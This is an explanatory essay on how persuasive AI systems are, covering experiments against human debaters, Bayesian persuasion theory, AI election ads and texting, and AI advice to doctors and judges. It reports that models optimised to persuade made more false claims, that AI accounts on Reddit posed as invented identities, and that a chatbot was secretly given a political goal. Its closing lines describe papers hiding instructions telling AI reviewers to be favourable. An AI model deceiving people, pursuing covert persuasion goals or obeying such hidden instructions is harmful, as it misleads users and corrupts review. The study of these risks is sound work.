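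Even in the "free" comparison, the humans faced some restrictions. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of their messages, and the humans could not type while waiting for a reply. Without these restrictions, a debater with three weeks' notice might have prepared long, factual answers to the most common objections. Such a debater would probably have done better than those in the experiment, though nobody has tested how much better.

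AI's advantage might also be smaller in a meeting than in a chat window. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, including time spent reading and thinking. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, they could have said over four times as much, while a talking AI would have to slow down to be understood. The advantage might shrink further if people also respond to a human's voice and presence, although Hackenburg and colleagues note that other researchers have found political videos only slightly more persuasive than text.

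For experts and officials, the most relevant form of persuasion is often a document. A scientist has months to write a paper and a lobbyist may have weeks to write a brief, so typing speed hardly matters, and either can easily fit 37 claims into a few pages. Neither of Hackenburg's comparisons tests this. The earlier studies of single messages are closer, and they found rough parity between AI and humans, although with much weaker models. Even if AI's briefs are no more persuasive than a skilled human's, AI may still transform this kind of advocacy by making good briefs nearly free. It would have a clearer advantage in a live written exchange with an official who keeps raising new objections, because a human would have to look up the answers.

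### Volunteers, strangers and experts

All the listeners were paid volunteers from an online panel. Simon points out that most of the best evidence on AI persuasion comes from people paid to talk to a chatbot, whereas an official can delete the message. The experiments therefore measure what a persuader can do once someone is listening, and provide little evidence about the first two steps in the chain from argument to decision.

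The persuaders and listeners were also strangers, so the humans couldn't draw on existing trust, which is one of the main advantages a human persuader can have. Patients, for example, may take advice from their own doctor that they would ignore from anyone else. The AI's lead over unknown debaters may not extend to people the listener knows and trusts.

Finally, none of the experiments recruited experts as listeners. The nearest evidence is a comparison of volunteers by how much they already knew about the issue. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. This modest drop is in the gap between AI and humans, so it does not show how far well-informed people moved in total. The comparison also covers only the range of knowledge found in an online panel, and a pensions economist knows far more about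 the state pension age than a volunteer at the 75th percentile.

Limited evidence suggests that AI arguments can impress specialists. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, an AI system that takes part in competitive policy debates, and reports that expert debate coaches preferred the arguments, evidence and cases it constructed. But debate coaches are not necessarily experts on the policy being debated, and someone can prefer an argument without changing their mind.

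If claim density is the main source of AI's advantage, that advantage is probably smaller with experts. The pensions economist will already know many of the 37 claims and will notice more of the false ones. But a human advocate would face the same problem and have fewer claims to offer, so the AI could still be more persuasive. It might, for example, cite a relevant study she hasn't read.

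## How much better could a persuader become?

AI systems have beaten champion debaters in typed conversations, though mainly by writing far more than a human can in the same time. Economists have calculated the most a persuader could achieve with an ideal listener, who reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader is trying to do. Nobody can calculate that limit for real listeners, so the best guide to how much further persuasion could go is how much more persuasive AI systems have become as their developers have improved them.

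### A prosecutor and a rational judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She thinks convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty are equally bad, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the judge knows his choices, and he must by law report the full results.

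If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He gets the most convictions with a test that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

| Out of 100 defendants | Test points to guilt | Test points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

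When the test points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 people out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as if she had ignored the test and acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor cannot get more than 60, because a rational listener's present belief already reflects any change she expects, so her possible future beliefs must average out to it. Let c be the share of defendants she convicts:

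0.3 = c × (belief when she convicts) + (1 − c) × (belief when she acquits)

Her belief in guilt is at least 0.5 when she convicts and at least 0 when she acquits. So 0.5 × c can be no more than 0.3, and c can be no more than 0.6. For any listener who starts out unconvinced, the same reasoning gives:

highest chance of persuading her = prior / belief she needs before acting

This limit is strict for a sceptical expert. Someone who gives a proposal a 10% chance of working, and would back it only at 80%, will back it at most one time in eight. A judge who required 95% certainty would convict at most 32% of defendants, barely more than if the judge knew who was guilty.

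The prosecutor's gain also depends on the judge having to choose between two verdicts. If an agency instead funded a programme in proportion to its confidence that the programme works, a clever choice of studies would sometimes raise the budget and sometimes lower it, but the average would stay the same.

### How real listeners differ from the judge

Real listeners and persuaders break most of the model's assumptions. Some of these failures make persuasion harder and others make it easier.

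In the model, the prosecutor knows the judge's prior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't. If he designs his test for a judge who starts at 30% and she starts at 25%, a result pointing to guilt raises her belief in the defendant's guilt only to 44%, and she acquits everyone. He could use a stricter test that would work at 25%, but a judge who did start at 30% would then convict 53% of defendants instead of 60%.

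Persuasion is also harder when people update too little. When a replication undermined a finding, the psychologists in McDiarmid's study changed their beliefs by about 60% as much as they should have. If a judge did the same, the evidence would have to justify a 63% belief in guilt to move the judge past 50%, which lowers the maximum conviction rate to about 47%.

The prosecutor may also be able to tamper with the results. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a firm that reads a central bank's report without knowing whether the country's leader has rewritten it. If we apply this to the courtroom, and the judge knows that the prosecutor can secretly rewrite 40% of reports, he can still get convictions in 60% of cases by making the official test stricter. If he can rewrite 45%, a report of guilt is never convincing enough, and she convicts nobody. A small increase in a persuader's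 power to lie can therefore leave him unable to persuade a rational listener at all.

A naive judge would be much easier to persuade. If she never asked about tests she wasn't shown, the prosecutor could convict almost anyone by ordering ten unreliable tests and showing her only the one that pointed to guilt. Unlike the ideal judge, real listeners also miss implications that a persuader can point out. A skilled persuader can look for each listener's particular weaknesses, so the 60% limit may be well below what is possible with real people.

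### Distrusting arguments one cannot check

A listener who knows she is easy to fool can protect herself by giving clever arguments little weight. Scott Alexander defends this habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a repost of an older essay. A friend had complained that few people have the basic skill of believing the conclusion of a valid argument they hear. Alexander at first agreed, then decided that this would be a terrible idea, because a good debater could talk such people into anything.

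His own example is from reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rearranged the chronology of ancient history to fit his theories. He found Velikovsky convincing, then found a rebuttal equally convincing, and then a reply to the rebuttal. He concluded that in a field he knew little about, false arguments sounded as good to him as true ones, so he should ignore the arguments and trust the professors.

Under Bayes' rule, specialists should be easier to persuade than outsiders with a good argument in their own field, because they have more reason to trust their own judgement of it. Suppose a sound argument always seems convincing, and an unsound one seems convincing to a layperson 95% of the time but to a specialist only 10% of the time. A convincing argument then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 for the layperson and 10 for the specialist. If both start out 10% confident that the argument is sound,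 the layperson should move to about 10.5% and the specialist to about 53%.

The habit blocks true arguments as well as false ones. Alexander accepts this for medicine, where doctors often ignore exciting new studies and many such studies turn out to be wrong. But a better persuader would make this problem worse. If an AI system could make unsound arguments that fooled the specialist half the time, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2, and she should move only to 18%. Honest advocates would also lose influence if she couldn't tell their arguments from the AI's.

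### What makes AI systems more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested several ways of making AI more persuasive. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The average set-up moved people by 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group.

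| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 pp |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 pp |
| A reward model choosing replies, with open-source models | 2.3 pp |
| A reward model choosing replies, with models that companies had already refined | 0.6 pp |
| Training on about 9,000 successful conversations | 0.3 pp (could be chance) |
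| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 pp |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 pp |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 pp |

Each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. At that rate, doubling the average effect of 9.4 points would take about 800,000 times as much computing power. Among the models that companies had refined in their own ways, the effect of scale was too small to distinguish from zero. For example, the newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which was probably several times larger.

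Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from its main body of text, made more difference. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, but one was 3.5 points more persuasive than the other. OpenAI has not explained what it changed, so the gain may have been a side effect of making the model more useful in other ways.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested training for persuasion more directly with a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move a listener. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the older GPT-4o. The same method barely improved the best models, but it could let a group with little money build a strong persuader.

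Personalisation had much less effect than many people fear. The researchers gave models the listener's opinion and her reasons for it, and in some tests also details such as her age, education and politics, but every version gained less than 1 point. Two techniques that human campaigners favour, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out her views before arguing, worked worse than telling the model to be persuasive.

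### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also about 13 percentage points less likely to be accurate than the older version's. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the open-source models' accuracy by about 2 points.

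The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason people were persuaded. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent facts, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. This leaves some hope that developers could build a persuader that is both effective and truthful. Training on successful conversations, for example, made models about 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

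To estimate the combined effect of all these methods, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose set-ups looked most persuasive. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, or 26.5 points for people who had disagreed at the start. The AI systems made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. These results reflect the best combination of methods available in early 2025, so they don't show the maximum effect possible.

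### Is persuasiveness still rising?

An earlier study of single messages had suggested that the limit was near. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write messages of about 200 words and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 Americans. The messages moved readers by 5.8 points on average. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. A model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) was about as persuasive as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were probably more than 40 times its size.

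The smallest models often wrote incoherent text, strayed off the topic or argued for the wrong side. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size made no significant difference. The best models already wrote clearly and stayed on topic every time, so they could not improve on either. In its account of the final version of the study, Bocconi University puts the likely gain from another tenfold increase in size at less than 1 point.

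The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, persuasiveness rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in model size, so each extra unit of size adds less. Conversation probably leaves more room for improvement than a short message, because a model can use what it knows to answer objections.

Results for more recent models are mixed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments, run in August and November 2025, that tested seven models on 19,145 Americans. In the first, chatbots raised support by about 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 14. The chatbots had a whole conversation to make their case, so this doesn't show that they argue better than the advocate.

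Only xAI's Grok 4 was tested in both experiments, so it offers a rough way to compare them. On the minimum wage, its effect fell from 12.7 points in the first experiment to 10.7 in the second, where the chatbots always argued against the listener's view. The newer Claude model scored 0.8 points higher than its predecessor and the newer GPT model 2.8 points higher, while the newer Gemini model scored 0.5 points lower. If the second test was harder, as Grok's result suggests, the other companies' models probably improved, but the differences are small, and chance could explain much of them.

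Chen and colleagues also found that the best instructions depend on the model. Telling GPT-5 to use facts and evidence cut its persuasive effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, while the same instructions seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is some evidence against the idea that persuasion works mostly by supplying information. A persuader can also sometimes gain more by rewriting a paragraph of instructions than by waiting for a larger model.

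An AI system could become much better at changing minds without becoming much better at getting people to act, because the two may require different skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The set-ups that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Providing information about the issue raised signing least of the eight strategies, by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7. The effect on signing was strongest among people who already supported the cause, while attitudes changed most among those who didn't.

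### Are humans already near the limit?

People who doubt that persuaders could become much better point out that very high levels of skill tend to appear in fields with fixed rules and clear results, such as chess and mathematics, while persuasion depends on mood, timing and what else the listener has heard recently. Few politicians have risen to power repeatedly in different countries or circumstances, so many who look like geniuses may have succeeded because they suited the moment. Salespeople seem to owe much of their success to finding willing customers and making many attempts. Unlike chess positions, people also learn to resist new tricks. Humans have been persuading each other for as long as they have had language, so evolution and culture may already have found most of the methods that work.

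The opposing view is that human limitations have kept persuaders from ever coming close to the limit of persuasion. A human persuader forgets details, gets tired or annoyed, and has only a few seconds to choose a reply. An AI system could remember everything the listener has said, rehearse hundreds of possible replies on simulated listeners, and learn from millions of conversations. On this view, the best human persuader is only a lower bound on how good persuasion can be. Some people have founded religions or talked their way from obscurity to the leadership of a country, and an AI system might combine their strengths.

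Historical examples are weak evidence for either side. If thousands of ambitious people try to lead a movement, a few will succeed spectacularly even if all are equally skilled. Dictators also had police and armies, so their power doesn't measure how well they could persuade. The small differences among human persuaders in experiments are consistent with a low limit on persuasive skill, but they would also appear if the limit were high and everyone were equally far below it.

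The reward model provides better evidence, because it tests whether persuaders lack feedback. It was trained on far more conversations than most people could hold in a career, yet it improved the best models by less than 1 point, which favours the sceptics. But the method was crude. It chose among replies the model would have written anyway, one turn at a time, so it couldn't plan a whole conversation or invent a new approach. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, seems to think better training is possible. Under its rules, Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most transcripts of their contests against debaters, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models.

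Persuaders will probably soon be unable to improve by making more claims. In the contests with debaters, an increase from 12 to 37 claims was associated with about 4 extra points. The same proportional increase again would mean about 114 claims. At the same number of words per claim, that is about 5,400 words, which most people would need over 20 minutes to read. Further improvement would have to come from choosing better claims or from something other than claims.

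Present results leave plenty of room for improvement. In those contests, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who opposed a policy before talking to the AI supported it afterwards, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to the various groups of humans. About half of the people who talked to the AI still didn't support the policy, though some may have had good reasons that no honest argument could overcome. For single conversations about familiar political issues, steady gains of a few points seem more likely than a sudden leap. Nobody has tested an AI system that talks to the same person for months and is trained throughout on what persuades her, so the evidence for a low limit is much weaker for such a system.

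### Argument, deception, bribes and threats

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Writers who think persuaders could become vastly better often include flattery, false urgency, emotional attachment, blackmail and payment. These can change what people do, but they have different limits from argument.

| | What it changes | What limits it | Does expert knowledge protect the listener? |
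|---|---|---|---|
| Better argument | Beliefs, through reasons she can inspect | The strength of the evidence | It lets her reject bad arguments, and she has no need of protection from good ones |
| Deception | Beliefs, through false or selective claims | Her ability and willingness to check | Often, within her own field |
| Bribes and threats | Her incentives | The persuader's money and power | No |

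Kamenica and Gentzkow's model rules out payments and threats. A prosecutor with a large enough bribe would get a conviction whatever the judge believed about the defendant. An AI system with money or stolen secrets might control an official in the same way, but that would be evidence of its resources, not its skill at argument.

Deception is harder to separate from argument because the two can look the same to the listener. In the contests with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether listeners felt the persuader had lied. A dishonest persuader therefore has a lot of room to become more persuasive with listeners like these.

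### What would happen with experts?

If the sceptics are right, better persuaders should make little extra progress with experts who can check their claims. Once an AI system has clearly presented the relevant evidence on a drug, extra skill would add nothing, and a cardiologist's view would shift about as far as the evidence justifies.

If human persuaders are far from the limit, AI systems should shift experts' views further as the systems improve, even when the experts have time to check the arguments. No cardiologist has read every relevant trial or noticed every implication of the ones she has read. An AI system that found a forgotten result, worked out how it applied to her question and answered her objections could legitimately change her mind. The gains would be largest in complicated or neglected subjects, and smallest where specialists have argued over the same evidence for decades.

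Researchers could test these predictions by having successive AI models argue for true and false answers to questions in the experts' own field, and giving the experts time to check each claim. In the quiz experiment, Claude was nearly twice as persuasive when it argued for the right answer as when it argued for the wrong one. If newer models moved experts further towards true answers but not false ones, the models would be getting better at argument. If they moved experts further towards both, checking would no longer be enough protection, and experts would have more reason to adopt Alexander's defence of ignoring arguments they couldn't refute.

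## Does AI persuasion work outside experiments and on expert audiences?

Much less is known about how well AI systems persuade voters, officials and judges, who are free to ignore a persuader, unlike the paid volunteers in the contests with debaters and canvassers. Most of the evidence concerns the public.

### The 2026 midterm elections

American campaigns spent about $50,000 on AI-made advertisements in 2024. In the 2026 midterm elections they spent at least $187 million on close to 300 of them, according to figures from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, cited in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. In Michigan, for example, the Republican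 Mike Rogers lost the Senate race to Abdul El-Sayed after putting out an advertisement that showed El-Sayed plotting inside a Trojan horse.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI advertising had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

The results rule out a large effect but provide little evidence about a small one. Polls already include the effect of any advertisement people saw before the pollster called, and many other things moved voters that year. AI-made advertisements were also a small part of the campaign. The tracking firm AdImpact had forecast about $10.8 billion of political advertising for the two-year cycle, and $187 million is less than 2% of that. Since the average advertisement in the 2016 presidential race moved voting intentions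 by less than one percentage point, AI versions could have been twice as effective as ordinary ones without noticeably changing the results.

The advertisements in the count may also be worse than the average advertisement made with AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that researchers found them by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for visuals that seemed AI-generated. This method would probably miss a campaign that used AI to write a better script or to make footage that nobody recognised as artificial. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, told NHPR that the advertisements were often absurd.

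These advertisements did not test AI's ability to persuade people in conversation, which is how it beat the debaters, because AI mostly supplied the pictures and did not talk to anyone.

### Chatbots that text voters

Some campaigns did use AI agents to text voters and chat with anyone who replied, supplying the agents with material the campaign had approved. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives figures for Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, and for Vector Political, a firm that runs such agents for many campaigns. Wisconsin Public Radio obtained figures from Defend Our Courts, a group that supported Chris Taylor's campaign for the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

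| Sender | Texts sent | Response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace Parsi's campaign | 23,000 | About 400 conversations | 1.7% |
| Vector Political | Over 3 million | Over 35,000 conversations | 1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts | Over 1.1 million | Over 10,000 replies | 0.9% |

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, gave a higher response rate of 5% to 10% of people in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). But the totals he gave in the same interview work out to about 1% of texts. Both figures could be right if the firm texts each person several times, or if it doesn't count one-word replies as conversations.

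Phone calls have done no better. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* reports that Matthew Diemer, a candidate for Congress in Ohio, tried an AI system in 2024 that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. Nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing a voice describe itself as an AI volunteer.

Few people reply to the texts, but Santalucia told CBS News that 10% to 20% of those who do stay in the conversation for at least an hour, several times as long as the typical chat in the experiments. All these figures measure engagement only. None of the campaigns has published a comparison of how texted and untexted people voted, so the effect on votes is unknown, and Tadepalli goes too far in saying that the texting didn't work.

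### What it costs to get a listener

Simon thinks such results are to be expected, because getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. The best attempt to estimate what attention costs is *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025). In its first survey experiment, a chatbot and a video of a human advocate each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. Effects faded at a similar rate in Hackenburg and colleagues' study of 19 models, where 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

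Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people to talk to the chatbot in the real world. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms, first offering nothing and then $1 for a conversation. They also priced a paid survey panel and, for comparison, estimated the cost of showing people an unskippable video advertisement on YouTube.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
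|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, survey panel | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the assumptions in the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that the YouTube advertisement would keep 1% of its survey effect in the real world, because people in surveys have to watch attentively. They asked 12 experts for estimates, and 1% was the lowest; the median was 14%, at which the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. They assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. Even if the advertisement keeps only 1%, the chatbot is cheaper only if it keeps at least half to three-quarters of its effect, depending on how the campaign recruits people. Someone who chooses to chat is probably more attentive than someone waiting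 for a YouTube video to start, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated what the chatbot would achieve.

Their figures on scale are more solid. The advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages in a conversation. That is a little under 1%, close to the rate for campaign texts. If the same share of 130 million American adults did so, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. Joe Biden won the three closest states in 2020 by about 43,000 votes combined, so 57,000 votes could decide an election if they were in the closest states. They would have very little effect if they were spread over the whole country.

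AI systems have become more persuasive since then. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models beat standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments, whereas the 2025 models had only matched them. A better model persuades more people per conversation, but it doesn't reach the 99 people in 100 who never start one. If Parsi's 400 conversations each had the 5-point effect in the table, they won him about 20 voters. At an assumed three cents a text, each voter would have cost about $35. That would be a good price, but he would have needed more people to text to win many more voters at that price.

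### Covert influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda also struggle to reach people. OpenAI's first report on such operations, in May 2024, described five run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models. OpenAI rated their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (posts that stay within one community on one platform) to 6 (a campaign that provokes a government response or violence). None scored above 2, as Tadepalli notes, and some had used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

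Later operations also seem to have struggled. CNA reported that the network analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts active on X before the 2026 midterms drew most of their attention from their own circles. An Iran-linked campaign that OpenAI described in October 2026 had published about 100 articles under false names since July 2025, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States rather than the election.

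These findings probably understate what covert operations achieve. Investigators are more likely to miss a skilful operation than a clumsy one, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to say that misuse of its products has little effect. Still, the findings fit outside research, which has found that AI increases propagandists' output. The extra output is useful to them only if people read it. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a Russian-linked news site that started using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. The site then published far more, and readers in a survey found the articles about as persuasive as before.

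### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The main evidence that AI persuasion works outside the lab comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite strangers to argue with them. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts there without telling the users. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments under invented identities, including a trauma counsellor, a rape victim and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

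Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, even slightly. In the researchers' draft paper, comments tailored to a user's age, sex, politics and other traits, which another model had guessed from the user's past posts, earned a delta about 18% of the time. Untailored comments earned one 17% of the time, comments from a model trained to imitate the forum's successful posts 9%, and human comments about 3%. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after the forum's moderators complained and Reddit threatened legal action.

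These were real users who did not know they were in an experiment, and the gap is large. But the 3% comes from ordinary users' comments, many of them hasty, and the researchers did not randomly assign who replied to whom. The deltas also don't show whether argument or deception changed a user's mind. A user persuaded by someone who falsely claimed to be a rape victim may have been responding to the claimed experience.

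The AI also didn't have to win people's attention, because the forum's rules allow people to post only if they are willing to discuss their view and can start replying within three hours. The experiment therefore shows that AI can persuade people outside a laboratory when they have asked for an argument, which very few recipients of a campaign text have done.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, because people come to it every day for help with other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what such a company could do by secretly giving its chatbot a political goal. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever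 the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

| | Shift in attitude | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 pp |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 pp |

The covert chatbot probably had less effect because economic policy seldom comes up when people ask for recipes or help with a spreadsheet, so it had few chances to argue and little time for each. The open conversation also came at the end of the eight weeks, which gave its effect less time to fade. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the difference, since it should have helped the covert chatbot. In an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling participants that a chatbot was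 trying to persuade them made it less persuasive.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. That is a fair point about persuaders who have to find an audience, but it is less reassuring about companies that already have one. If the 1-point shift is real and holds up at scale, secret instructions to a chatbot with 100 million users would change about a million answers on that policy, compared with the 57,000 votes that Chen and colleagues estimated for a nationwide advertising campaign. However, an opinion about one economic policy matters much less than a vote, and secret instructions affecting so many people might well leak.

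### Letters to legislators and regulators

There is much less evidence on experts and institutions. No published study seems to have tested whether AI systems or skilled human persuaders change more minds in the same expert audience. The closest studies measure whether officials answer AI-written letters and whether professionals follow AI advice.

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) ran the main experiment on officials. In 2020 they had OpenAI's GPT-3 write hundreds of advocacy letters on six issues, using human-written letters as examples. They then sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, with AI-written and human-written letters assigned at random. On three issues, legislators replied to both about equally often. On the other three, they replied less often to the AI's letters, by only about two percentage points on average.

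A model from 2026 would presumably close the gap. The experiment shows that AI-written letters can pass as ordinary correspondence, but legislators' offices answer many letters they disagree with, so the replies are not evidence that the letters change votes.

AI-written messages may influence legislators just by passing as ordinary correspondence, because legislators respond to signs of what their voters want, as they did in Bergan's experiments. Someone who invents constituents could sway a legislator without a good argument, because the legislator would be responding sensibly to false information about public opinion.

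Public consultations have the same weakness. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for the poor. They made up more than half of all comments, and people in a follow-up test could not tell them from human ones. Weiss then withdrew them.

In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that opponents had sent the agency more than 20,000 emails through CiviClick, a platform that uses AI to help write them, and that some of the supposed senders told staff they knew nothing about the emails. In so close a vote, the emails may have affected the outcome. But gas companies and some local governments were also fighting the rules, and nobody can say how the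 board would have voted without the emails.

### Doctors who get advice from AI

Researchers have tested AI persuasion far more thoroughly on doctors than on officials. In a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered questions about risk and treatment. They then saw advice from GPT-4 and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a black female patient describe the same symptoms.

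An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) had a very different result. Another 50 doctors worked through difficult diagnoses, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, although GPT-4 on its own scored about 92%. The two trials used different tasks, but they also presented the advice differently. Every doctor in the chest pain trial saw GPT-4's view, while those in the diagnosis trial had to decide what to ask. Some may have used the model like a search engine or set aside answers that contradicted their own. It appears to be hard to get doctors' attention even when they have volunteered for a trial of the system.

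Doctors also follow wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

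Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but even the very experienced ones misread more than half of the images that came with one. This effect is much larger than the one human visitors typically had on doctors' prescribing. But agreeing with a suggestion on a screen takes a doctor no effort, whereas doctors have to keep up a new prescribing habit through hundreds of busy appointments.

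It does not seem to matter much whether doctors think advice comes from a machine. Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 265 doctors advice on chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it carried the AI label, but wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy under either label.

In most of these trials, the doctors were responding to a recommendation rather than a sustained attempt to change their minds. A more persuasive case might move them further, but perhaps not towards the truth. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 members of the public to predict outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw an AI prediction, and some also saw an explanation of it in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive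 language. Explanations made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy did not improve. These participants had no expertise in the task. Specialists may be better at spotting a bad explanation, though a study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gives some reason for doubt. When 457 hospital clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI system, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points, and highlighting the parts of the X-ray the system had relied on did not significantly reduce the drop.

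### AI-written arguments in court

Lawyers already use AI to write arguments for judges, though the public mostly hears about the failures. Since 2023, judges in many countries have caught lawyers, and people representing themselves, citing cases that AI had made up. We can learn little about persuasion from the hundreds of known examples, because a sound AI-written brief looks like any other brief and nobody records whether it won.

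In a Georgia divorce dispute, a trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two cases that did not exist. In June 2025 the state's court of appeals threw out the order, fined the lawyer $2,500 and said the fake cases had probably come from AI. Judges have the expertise to catch a fake citation in a few minutes, but it protects them only if they check. This judge apparently did not, perhaps because courts have long relied on lawyers not to invent cases.

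### When the listener is a language model

Some institutions have begun to hand part of the judging to AI. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews its decisions. Some scientific reviewers have also handed over part of their judging, but less openly. Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text, estimated that AI had written about a fifth of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to be favourable, some of them in white text on a white background.

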